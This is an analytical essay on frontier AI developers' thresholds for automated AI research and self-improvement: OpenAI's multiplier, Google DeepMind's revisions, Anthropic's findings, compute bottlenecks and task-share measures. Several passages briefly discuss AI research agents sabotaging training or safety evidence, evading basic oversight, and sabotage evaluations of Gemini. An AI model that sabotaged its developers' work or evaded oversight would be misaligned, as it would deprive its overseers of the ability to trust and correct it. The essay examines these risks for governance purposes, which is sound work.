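*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on LessWrong in May 2026, argued that the Critical threshold would come too late, that nobody could measure it, and that OpenAI should not be the one to decide when a model had reached it. The three-year estimate mentioned earlier comes from this critique.

The estimate takes "several months" to mean six. It also assumes that progress jumps straight from its normal pace to five times that pace and then stays there:

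progress before the trigger = speed-up × time it must last = 5 × 6 months = 30 months

Six months at a fivefold speed-up would produce two and a half years of progress, which the critique rounds up to three. If "several" means three months, the total is 15 months; if it means nine, it is almost four years. At OpenAI's figure of four weeks per generation, six months would fit six or seven improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3. By the end, the model that started the acceleration would be several generations old, and it is unclear which model's development OpenAI would have to halt.

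The estimate is too low because it assumes a sudden jump. Suppose the pace instead climbs steadily from normal to five times normal over one year. The average over that year is three times normal, so three years of progress happen before the six months begin, and the total is five and a half years.

The critique contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two, but the larger difference is that Anthropic can act on an expected doubling, while OpenAI's multiplier is most naturally read as requiring months of observed speed-up. The factors themselves explain less than they seem to, because a developer that watches progress run at double speed for a full year also lets two years of progress go by. At five times the normal pace, though, there is less calendar time to react.

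OpenAI can reasonably reply that, under its framework, the multiplier is only one way to reach Critical, and a superhuman research agent could trigger the halt before any speed-up appears in the record. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, and it promises to start work on safeguards once a system seems likely to cross a threshold. It acted on Astra's hacking abilities when it could no longer rule out that they had reached Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and said it would slow or stop development if it could not make a system safe enough.

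This answers part of the objection. OpenAI could well act before the multiplier is met, but it would have to rely on its own forecast, and the framework has no rule for making one. The critique is also right that the leading indicator helps little here, because OpenAI describes no test for a superhuman researcher. If a model counts only once it surpasses the best human researchers, much of the acceleration may already have happened by then.

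### Measurement and outside judgment

The critique's complaint about measurement is harder to answer, because OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or explain how to tell whether two steps between models are equally large. A company chooses when to release a model and what to call it, so it could change the apparent number of generations without changing its research. OpenAI may be developing a better unit. In a November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration*, it included its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index among the research outputs it tracks, but Version 2 does not connect the threshold to any such index.

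The critique, however, overstates the risk that a fivefold acceleration might be lost in measurement error. It relies on an estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress in pretraining with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a factor of three. A fivefold change is larger than that, and some of the error would cancel if OpenAI used the same method for both periods. A doubling would be much easier to miss. Requiring a high factor delays the trigger, but it also makes a real acceleration easier to distinguish from noise.

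The objection about outside judgment is based on the system card for GPT-5.5, where self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. The same was true of GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI reported outside testing by SecureBio for biology and by Irregular for cybersecurity, but only its own tests for self-improvement. Under version 2, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators, when feasible, for models that it judges need deeper testing.

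OpenAI could fairly respond that much of the evidence on research speed is inside the company, where outside testers can't easily see it. But that is a reason to give evaluators more access, and it doesn't require leaving the decision to the developer. OpenAI has also argued that developers should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and has started publishing its own figures. Outsiders can use these figures to question a classification, but they can't change it.

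The critique also objects to what it calls an escape hatch, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

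These conditions make the clause narrower than the nickname suggests, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause makes more sense for biological weapons than for AI research, because a terrorist could turn to the less protected model. Runaway research at OpenAI would add to the danger from a rival's research, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could relax its precautions without increasing the overall risk.

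The critique proposes instead that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon, evaluated by an independent body, passes two months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Two months is the critique's rough estimate of how long a good researcher, working without AI, needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The critique acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary. Given that the horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, its stated hope in May was that this threshold would leave roughly two years to prepare.

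This would be much easier to apply than "superhuman", and it could take effect before progress sped up at all. But it would need to specify whether "two months" means working time or calendar time. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, while two calendar months is about 1,460. The difference is slightly more than two doublings, so the choice moves the trigger by seven or eight months. A time horizon also measures the tasks a model can finish, which is only weak evidence of how much faster a company's research is going. A developer that used huge numbers of agents on shorter tasks could speed up its research well before its models passed a two-month time horizon.

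## How Google DeepMind wrote and rewrote its threshold

Since its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, Google DeepMind has had two thresholds for AI research, one based on how much AI speeds up the research and the other on the jobs it could replace. It has kept both through three revisions but reworded each. Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the latest on its public list of versions and appears to still be in force.

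| Version | Speed-up | Automation | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Level 1: "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely", for example by "improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X" | Level 2: a model that "could fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" for much less than human researchers cost | None assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Uplift level 1: "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Autonomy level 1: "can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost" | Level 3 for uplift, Level 4 for autonomy |
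| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | Acceleration level 1: "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Automation level 1: "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs" | Level 3 for acceleration, Level 4 for automation |

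### The threefold speed-up of 2024

In version 1.0, Google asked what a model could do if a leading lab deployed it widely, and gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a significant acceleration. A model also counted if it could speed up other research groups by a comparable amount, because Google's main concern was that malicious developers would obtain the model. The second level was full automation of the research pipeline at a fraction of what human researchers cost. Google thought this could lead to "hyperbolic growth", in which the growth rate keeps rising.

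Google planned to test its models well before they reached either level. It aimed to evaluate them each time effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The tests had to be easy enough for a model to pass while it was still that far below the threshold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, sixfold growth takes about nine months. That is a generous buffer, but a model that sped up research would shorten it when the company most needed the time.

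Google originally said that if a model passed the tests before the precautions were ready, it would pause the model's deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In version 2.0 the company wrote only that its response "may involve" a pause, and since version 3.0 it has not mentioned pausing. It now lists the conditions under which a model is acceptable for further development or release. A model that did not meet these conditions would presumably have to wait, though Google does not say so.

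### How the number disappeared

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) changed its example from a tripling of algorithmic progress to a doubling of AI progress, compared with the pace in 2020–2024. This may have lowered the threshold less than it appears, because algorithms account for only part of AI progress, so tripling their pace would less than triple overall progress. The company also renamed the two levels "uplift" and "autonomy". The name "uplift" was slightly misleading, since an AI that replaced researchers outright would also have met that level's definition if progress doubled.

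Less than eight months later, Google removed both the factor and the baseline years, and renamed the levels "acceleration" and "automation". In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the announcement of version 3.0, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had sharpened its definitions to pick out the most critical threats, but they did not mention removing the factor.

The definition of the speed-up level had become less precise. To be testable, a speed-up threshold needs a factor, a baseline and a measure of progress. Version 1.0 had a factor and a measure, and it implied a baseline of research without the model. Version 2.0 had a factor and a baseline but didn't define "AI progress". Since version 3.0, the definition has had only "substantially" as the factor, "historical rates" as the baseline and "AI progress" as the measure.

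The earlier numbers were only examples and never bound the company, but outsiders could use them to argue about whether Google had reached the threshold. If Google's research were running at 1.6 times its old pace, a reader of version 2.0 could point out that this fell short of the example. Under the current wording, Google could defend saying either that it had reached the threshold or that it had not.

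The phrase "historical rates" also leaves open how far back to look. If progress speeds up by 30% a year for three years, it ends up more than twice as fast as it was at the start. But an assessor who compared each year only with the one before might never call the change substantial. Using fixed years as the baseline, such as 2020–2024, avoids this problem.

The company explained its approach two months later, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It had identified four main threats from automated research:

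- malicious actors could develop dangerous AI more easily;
- developers could come to depend on AI assistants that subtly subvert their work;
- large gaps in automation could destabilise international relations or concentrate economic power;
- progress could become too fast for oversight and government to keep up.

Google did not try to calculate how much a model adds to each of these threats, because they are abstract and have no historical data. Instead, it set the levels where it judged, overall, that stronger precautions were needed. The lack of data is a good reason not to derive a number from a risk estimate. But a company can also choose a number by judgment, as Google had done twice, and others can then check whether progress has reached it.

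Vague wording gives more power to whoever applies it, in this case Google. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the latest update an improvement but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

### From "could" to "has been used"

The change of verb may matter more than the removal of the number. Version 1.0 covered models that could speed up research if a lab deployed them. Version 2.0 also covered models that had already sped up research, and since version 3.0 only those count. Google now has to find that people have used the model for AI development, that progress has sped up substantially, and that the model's use caused the speed-up.

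One argument for the new wording is that after using a model for months, a developer can look at what happened to its own research, instead of having to extrapolate from tests on small tasks to what the model could do if a lab deployed it widely. The new wording also avoids a false alarm over a model that does well on benchmarks but turns out to be of little use in the lab.

The drawback is that the speed-up has to happen before the threshold applies. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, when staff may have used it for only a few weeks. That is probably too short for any change in the pace of progress to show. If the definition is read literally, a new model could hardly ever meet it at that point, however capable. If a speed-up became visible a year later, several models would have contributed to it, and Google, like Anthropic, has no rule for deciding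 which of them crossed the threshold.

The wording also fits poorly with the purpose of protecting a model's weights, because the danger of theft depends on what the model can do, not on how its owner has used it. If Google built a powerful research model but lacked the chips to run it widely, theft would be just as dangerous, yet the model would not have reached the acceleration level. A threshold based on past use conflicts with Google's own definition of its thresholds as the minimum capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm.

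### The team a model would have to replace

The automation level became more specific over the same period. Google replaced "the AI R&D pipeline" with the work of its own research teams, which an assessor can examine. The level still depends on what a model "can" do.

Version 2.0 made the cost condition easier to meet by changing it from "a fraction of human labour costs" to a competitive cost. Google DeepMind specified that the comparison was with people who use AI tools themselves, so the test gets harder as the tools improve and each researcher gets more done. Since version 3.0, Google has required approximately comparable "all-inclusive" costs, and it no longer specifies whether the people in the comparison have AI tools.

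The answer could depend on what "all-inclusive" covers. A team might spend $10 million a year on staff and $90 million on computing power for its experiments. An AI that did the staff's work for $30 million would cost three times as much as the staff. But if the cost of the experiments is included for both, the totals are $120 million with the AI and $100 million with the staff, a difference of only 20%. On this broader reading, a model could cross the threshold while still costing much more than the people it replaced.

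"Any team" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model can replace every team, including those that choose research directions, or that it can replace at least one. On the second reading, a model that could replace only a small group doing routine work would cross the threshold. Google recommends such strong security because a thief could quickly reach far more powerful capabilities, and that reason makes sense only on the first reading. The framework would be clearer with "every team".

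### Why the two levels call for different security

In 2024 Google had its own security scale, from 0 to 4, but did not assign a level to any of its thresholds. Since version 2.0 it has used the RAND scale, with Level 3 for the speed-up threshold and Level 4 for automation. Level 3 may include measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone and make it harder to copy data out. Level 4 adds measures to isolate the weights, protect the data centres and leave attackers fewer ways in. Google recommends only a strengthened Level 2 for models that significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

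Google gives arguments for and against strict security at the acceleration level. Someone who stole such a model could move faster towards still more powerful ones, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. But Google expects the acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", so the weights alone matter less, and very strict security would slow innovation. The agents in a large lab might rely on years of internal code, records of past experiments and software for allocating chips, none of which a thief would get by taking only the weights. A model that can do a whole team's work by itself would presumably lose less of its value when stolen.

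Google DeepMind added the argument about workflows in version 3.0, seven months after it first recommended Level 3. The argument is persuasive if the attacker is a criminal gang, but weaker if the attacker is a rival developer or a state with its own engineers and chips, which could build the model into its own workflows. Google DeepMind noted that most of its threat models for automated research involve well-resourced actors, and Level 4 is meant to stop attacks by states.

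Google also leaves itself room to depart from the recommendations. It presents them as a minimum for the whole field and believes they would do little good if only some developers followed them. It can accept weaker security for its own model if that security matches or exceeds what other developers use for models with similar capabilities. If every developer used that rule, each could justify its security by citing the others', and none would have to improve. Google can also accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

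### Precautions inside the company

A model that reaches either level also needs a safety case, a written argument that its developer has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Under version 2.0, Google reviewed the safety case only before making a model generally available. Version 3.0 extended the review to large-scale internal use. Flynn and colleagues explained that a model at these levels might act in ways nobody had directed, and that developers would probably build it into their own research.

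In version 3.1, Google changed "large scale" internal use to "high-risk" internal use and gave automating AI research as an example. Even a small deployment can therefore need a review. This makes sense because a few agents with access to the training code could do a lot of damage. OpenAI's High level for self-improvement has no such requirement. Google requires the safety case only for use, not for further development.

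Version 3.1 also has a lower level, called a "tracked capability level", for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its deployment and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk from a misaligned model, including from internal use. Some precautions against sabotage can therefore start before AI has automated a team or sped up progress.

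None of this slows research down if society can't keep up with it. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind acknowledged that automated research might require measures beyond security and deployment safeguards, so that safety work and social institutions could adapt to faster progress, and said it was researching such measures. Version 3.1 still has only security and deployment safeguards.

### Alert thresholds and Google's own research speed

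Google sets its alert thresholds below the thresholds they warn about, to give early warning. In version 1.0 the gap was the sixfold buffer described above, but Google now defines alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than those thresholds. Google can base the alerts on test results, expert judgment and other information. It may test more often or adjust the alerts if faster progress makes the safety buffer too small.

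In cybersecurity, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, enough to trigger the alert. Google had also prepared 13 harder challenges that simulated attacks from start to finish. Gemini solved none of them, and Google concluded that the model was still below the threshold.

Under version 3.1, Google can also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if the risks remain acceptable and the model's capabilities are still far from the real threshold. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, but it also lets a company whose models keep triggering alerts make the alerts less sensitive.

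If Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it records this and takes precautions. In 2025 it did so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, until further analysis showed that the model had not crossed it. Anthropic, by contrast, now treats a threshold as not crossed when the evidence is unclear.

Google's assessors may use the company's own record of speeding up its research as evidence. This could make up for some of the delay that the wording "has been used" creates, because a small speed-up inside the company could warn of a substantial one. In version 3.0, Google explicitly allowed the alert to rest on this record instead of test scores. Google removed that explicit permission from version 3.1, but the broad definition of an alert still allows it.

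The provision is optional, however, and Google doesn't say in the framework what it would measure. Surveys of researchers, the time to finish an experiment and gains in algorithmic efficiency could all give different answers. The record also depends on how quickly Google's staff adopt new models. If they are slow to use agents, or security rules keep the agents away from important code, the record will understate what the same model could do for a less careful developer.

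### What Google has found in its models

Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither research level. It based this on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. Google left out two tasks that need internet access and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. In most cases only the best attempt counted. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was still "substantially below the alert threshold".

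These tests measure automation, but Google DeepMind also used them to judge acceleration. Because the model fell below the alert for automation, Google concluded that it was "not yet capable of substantially accelerating the rate of AI progress". The report doesn't measure how fast Google's research was going. Google also assessed the model under the old definition, based on what a model could do, two months after changing the definition to what a model has done. That was practical for a new model, but it suggests that assessors can't really use the current definition before release.

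Google argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores poorly on it is unlikely to speed up progress much. This was probably right for Gemini 3 Pro, but it is risky as a general rule, because a model can fail at long tasks on its own and still save researchers a great deal of time when they direct it. Google keeps two levels because either capability could raise some of the risks without the other.

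Outside testers examined a different danger, that a model doing research might sabotage that research. They found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but not consistently able to carry out complex, multi-step sabotage. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way while working inside the company.

Google published less about the next models. According to the forum review *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reported gains in machine-learning research and no new alerts, but gave few details. Google DeepMind (2026) stated in its August 2026 card for a set of audio models that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then its most generally capable models, had reached none of its critical or tracked levels.

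The company discussed the subject at more length in October, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Alongside its assessment against the formal levels, it assessed the risks from automated research more broadly. It found no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Both can be true because the steps that still need people can slow the whole process.

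In 2024 Google DeepMind had classed automated research as a misuse risk, but it placed this assessment under "Loss of Control". A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had reached a threshold of their own. Their announcements don't contradict Google's findings, because a model can reach OpenAI's High level without any end-to-end acceleration, and Anthropic relied partly on forecasts.

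## Deciding whether to track replacement or speed-up

A drafter first has to decide which danger the threshold should detect, because replacement and speed-up can each happen without the other. The developers' frameworks point to three dangers: AI systems doing research might sabotage the models they help build, progress might outpace safety work, and a stolen model might help a rival.

### Matching the dangers to the criteria

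The risk of sabotage depends mainly on whether AI replaces human researchers. AI systems that do research without close supervision could tamper with how a company trains its next models, or with the evidence it uses to judge whether they are safe, even if they worked no faster than the people they replaced. Jobs replaced is therefore the natural measure for this risk, but a rough one, because an AI with wide access to training code could do harm long before it could do anyone's whole job. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this risk, which covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing. Anthropic also warns that once AI has automated research, it may produce much of the analysis behind the risk assessments, so reviewers should allow for the possibility that a model has manipulated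 the evidence.

The danger that AI development will outrun safety work depends on total speed. If the time between model generations drops from twelve months to six, a safety team has half as long to study each one, whether the cause was automated researchers or a large delivery of chips. An acceleration multiplier tracks this danger well. Anthropic's version covers only part of the danger, because it counts only a doubling that automation plausibly caused, but that kind of speed-up is also the most likely to cause further speed-up.

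Neither criterion exactly fits the risk of theft, which depends on how much of the speed-up a thief gets along with the model's weights. If much of the speed-up depends on company workflows that the thief doesn't get, as Google expects, a threshold based on jobs replaced is the better guide because it identifies models that are valuable by themselves. But the thief also needs enough computing power to use the model, so theft matters most if the thief is a rival with plenty of chips and few good researchers. The owner's rate of progress is poor evidence of how much such a rival would gain.

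### Four combinations

| | Little acceleration | Large acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| **Little substitution** | Anthropic in spring 2026, on a sceptical estimate: neither criterion applies | Anthropic in autumn 2026: only the speed-up criterion applies |
| **Full substitution** | An all-AI research staff short of chips for experiments: only the job criterion applies | An all-AI research staff with plenty of chips: both apply |

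The spring case comes from Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Todd instead used an outside estimate of 1.6 times, and calculated that this would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic itself estimated that even a fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress. A large productivity gain can therefore leave a company well short of a speed-up threshold.

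By autumn the uplift seems to have been much larger. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessment relied on most heavily, but the main conclusions are public. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI probably accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

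Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour would have to increase to double the pace of capability growth. Part of that growth comes from larger training runs, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner at this pace, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve.

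AI can speed up research while researchers stay in their jobs and still choose what to work on. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's June account of AI building itself, engineers would get far more done even if Claude never developed good judgment about research directions, because people would handle only a small part of the work.

In theory, too, partial automation can speed up research considerably. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks in which neglecting one holds back the rest. With the model's values, an unlimited supply of AI labour for half of the tasks would let the same staff do up to about six times as much research, since people could concentrate on the other half. The model allows runaway progress even though AI never takes over every task. A threshold set at full replacement could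 therefore go unmet even during the most extreme acceleration.

AI can replace a company's researchers without speeding up research much, but only if something else the research needs, such as chips, is scarce. Suppose the researchers design 500 experiments a week, which is as many as the company's chips can run. The company then replaces all of them with AI systems that design 5,000. It can still run only 500, so research speeds up only to the extent that the AI systems are better at picking promising experiments. People might no longer understand how the company's models are made, which is when sabotage is hardest to catch, but a speed-up threshold would not detect this loss of understanding.

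A shortage of chips to run the AI researchers themselves would have a similar effect. In Tadepalli's model, if AI becomes able to do more tasks but no cheaper to run, the company only spreads the same chips over more tasks. This matters for job-replacement thresholds that let AI cost much more than staff. Anthropic counts AI as a substitute at up to five times the cost of its staff, so a company could meet that condition with AI labour too expensive to use in large amounts.

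If the AI researchers are cheap enough to run in huge numbers and the company has the chips to test what they propose, all three dangers are present at once and either criterion would apply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor unaided. Economists disagree about whether such a system would also make progress much faster.

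### Does computation limit automated research?

Those who expect a compute bottleneck argue that ideas are worth little until somebody tests them, and that the decisive tests are expensive. A method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Each experiment costs more as those models grow. Adding researchers, human or artificial, would then mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

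Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute labour for computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and they used how far each company shifted from staff to chips in response to estimate an elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means a company can fairly easily use labour in place of chips, while 0 means extra labour adds nothing without extra chips.

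Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depended entirely on how they measured compute. When they used raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so a large increase in AI labour could speed up research considerably. When they used the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, the elasticity was statistically indistinguishable from 0. In that case, automated research would lead to runaway progress only if each improvement made the next one proportionally easier to find. If that were true, human researchers could cause runaway progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

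Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. The version based on experiments seems closer to how the work is done, and allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer if plain computing power were the right measure. But that version has weaker data, because they had to assume that every company's research computing was a third of its training computing every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They also had only 27 observations and estimated many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

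Chips may not be the only limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits progress. For example, if low-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI research can at most double its efficiency. Better methods have also helped most in larger models, so they might add little without more training chips. One reply is that developers looked for methods suited to ever larger computers because they expected to have them, and might find different methods if the supply of chips stopped growing.

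The best theoretical argument against a compute bottleneck is that the number of useful experiments researchers can run with a given amount of compute is not fixed. They can design tests more carefully, drop bad ideas before testing them, and learn from small models. If a developer could predict the behaviour of a frontier model from runs a thousandth of its size, it could run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu show that extrapolating from small runs doesn't remove the bottleneck if AI is only as good at it as people are. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI researchers will keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

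The supply of chips can grow too, since better models bring in revenue to buy more chips, although buying them and building data centres takes time. Meanwhile, OpenAI has been shifting its existing chips towards running AI models that write code. Cunningham and colleagues cite its July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The company evidently thinks that AI labour is now worth running on chips it could have used for experiments.

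METR's findings at Anthropic are the most direct evidence for acceleration. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But training compute is separate from the compute used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers suddenly had many more ideas to test would have a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. If Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

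The argument uses a simple model in which labour contributes slightly more than chips, so doubling labour alone would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both would make it twice as fast. Cotra's tenfold uplift would also shrink to two to three times the labour to start with, given a matching increase in chips for experiments. Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, not from a direct count. Until Anthropic publishes one, its doubled pace could be mostly the result of AI labour, or of new chips relieving a bottleneck.

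Tadepalli's October model simulates whether AI labour could keep progress accelerating with no new staff or chips. Progress kept accelerating in only 49% of the simulations, even though the model leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments or training. AI's range of skills is probably growing fast enough, but it is uncertain whether the cost of running AI is falling fast enough, and published estimates of how fast it is falling differ by a factor of ten. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations where costs fell most slowly, and in 85% of the fifth where they fell fastest. A shortage of chips for experiments would presumably lower these figures. But a framework that sets its threshold at a doubling doesn't require sustained acceleration, and a doubling can happen under much weaker conditions.

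### Which threshold comes first

If labour can make up for scarce experiments to a reasonable degree, the pace of progress will probably double before AI can replace a whole research staff, because AI can speed up most of the work while people still do the parts it is bad at. Anthropic's experience so far fits this. In November it declared that it had met a threshold, which Zinner describes as the doubling of the pace of progress rather than the replacement of its researchers.

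If near-frontier experiments limit the pace of progress, the order reverses. AI could take over all of the research while progress continued at about the same pace, and the doubling might arrive only with a large new supply of chips. A few human skills, such as choosing research directions, might instead hold back everything else. The company would then reach neither threshold until AI acquired those skills, and it might cross both at almost the same time, with little warning from either.

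Which threshold is reached first also depends on which jobs must be replaced. AI would probably be able to replace junior researchers before it doubles the speed of progress, but the whole staff only afterwards. Todd reports that in a survey of 18 researchers at Anthropic in the spring, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Todd estimates that progress was then only about 1.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI.

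A framework with only a speed-up threshold would therefore miss the company whose AI researchers are waiting for chips, along with most of the sabotage risk there. A framework with only a full-replacement threshold would miss a company in Anthropic's position, which is close to the objection METR raised in May. On the evidence of 2026, the second omission is more urgent because speed-up appears to have come before replacement, though a severe chip shortage could change that. In either case, a drafter mainly worried about sabotage needs a further threshold based on what AI systems can access and how closely people check their work, since a model can do serious damage without replacing anyone or speeding anything up.

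## Defining the job to be automated

AI may be able to replace a junior researcher long before it can replace a whole research staff, so a threshold based on replacement is only as clear as its description of the job. Whoever writes the threshold has to decide whose job it covers, how much of that job the AI must do, how much the AI may cost, how much supervision it may get, and which year's version of the job counts.

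### Whose job

The developers have chosen an entry-level researcher (Anthropic in 2024), a mid-career engineer (OpenAI), a team (Google) and an entire research staff (Anthropic now). These jobs differ mainly in how much of the work is deciding what to do. An entry-level researcher usually gets an assignment that someone else has thought through, whereas a team plans its own experiments and a whole staff also decides which lines of research to drop. In June, Anthropic's models were much weaker at choosing experiments than at carrying them out. Moving the threshold from a junior job to a team, and then to the whole staff, therefore mostly adds work that AI does badly.

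Job titles also differ between companies. OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A threshold shared by several companies needs to describe the work as well as give a job title.

A job title can also understate the change. Once a company's AI can do an entry-level researcher's job, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow, rather than adding one person per hire. But the number of copies is a poor guide to the gain. Cotra points out that a tenfold gain in research labour is worth more than giving every researcher a team of ten, because ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research as much as it has by hiring any number of people.

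### Whole roles and shares of tasks

A whole-role definition is met when AI can do everything the holder of a job does. A task-share definition breaks the job into tasks and sets the proportion that AI must do. Economists usually track automation by task, often with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, proposes a similar list for AI research, with more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch uses its own judgment to rate each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

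In September, Anthropic applied Epoch's levels of automation to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was.

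By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index weights tasks by human working time.

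Under a whole-role definition, the August result would have been only that AI had not replaced the staff. The task share showed how quickly the work was changing, which a company needs to know in order to prepare. But a high task share can make replacement look closer than it is, because the tasks in a job depend on each other. Suppose an AI succeeds at 95% of individual tasks, and a project consists of twenty tasks that each depend on the one before. The AI would finish the project without a failure only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). Whoever has to notice and repair the failures is still doing part of the job.

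A whole-role definition also covers work that nobody thought to list, such as noticing that a colleague's result looks wrong. But nobody can say exactly what the role contains, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

### What a share of the work is worth

A task share does not translate directly into a gain in output. Suppose AI instantly does a share *p* of the work, measured by the time it would take a researcher without AI, and the researcher uses the freed time to do more projects of the same kind. Each project now takes only the remaining share of the old time, so:

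greatest possible output = 1 / (1 − p)

If AI does 50% of the work, output can at most double. At 90% the limit is tenfold, and at 95% it is twentyfold. The part that people still do sets the limit, so once AI does its 90% instantly, making it better at that part adds nothing.

Kwa, a METR researcher, made the same kind of argument about programming in a forum post on Anthropic's productivity figures. If non-coding work is a strict bottleneck, even an unlimited speed-up in coding can produce only a limited increase in the amount of code. A reader calculated that if non-coding work originally took half of the time, the amount of code could at most double.

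People also have to check what the AI produces. Let *c* be the time that checking takes, as a fraction of the time a person would have needed to do the same work:

output = 1 / ((1 − p) + c × p)

| Share done by AI | No checking | Checking takes 10% of the old time | Checking takes 20% | Checking takes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
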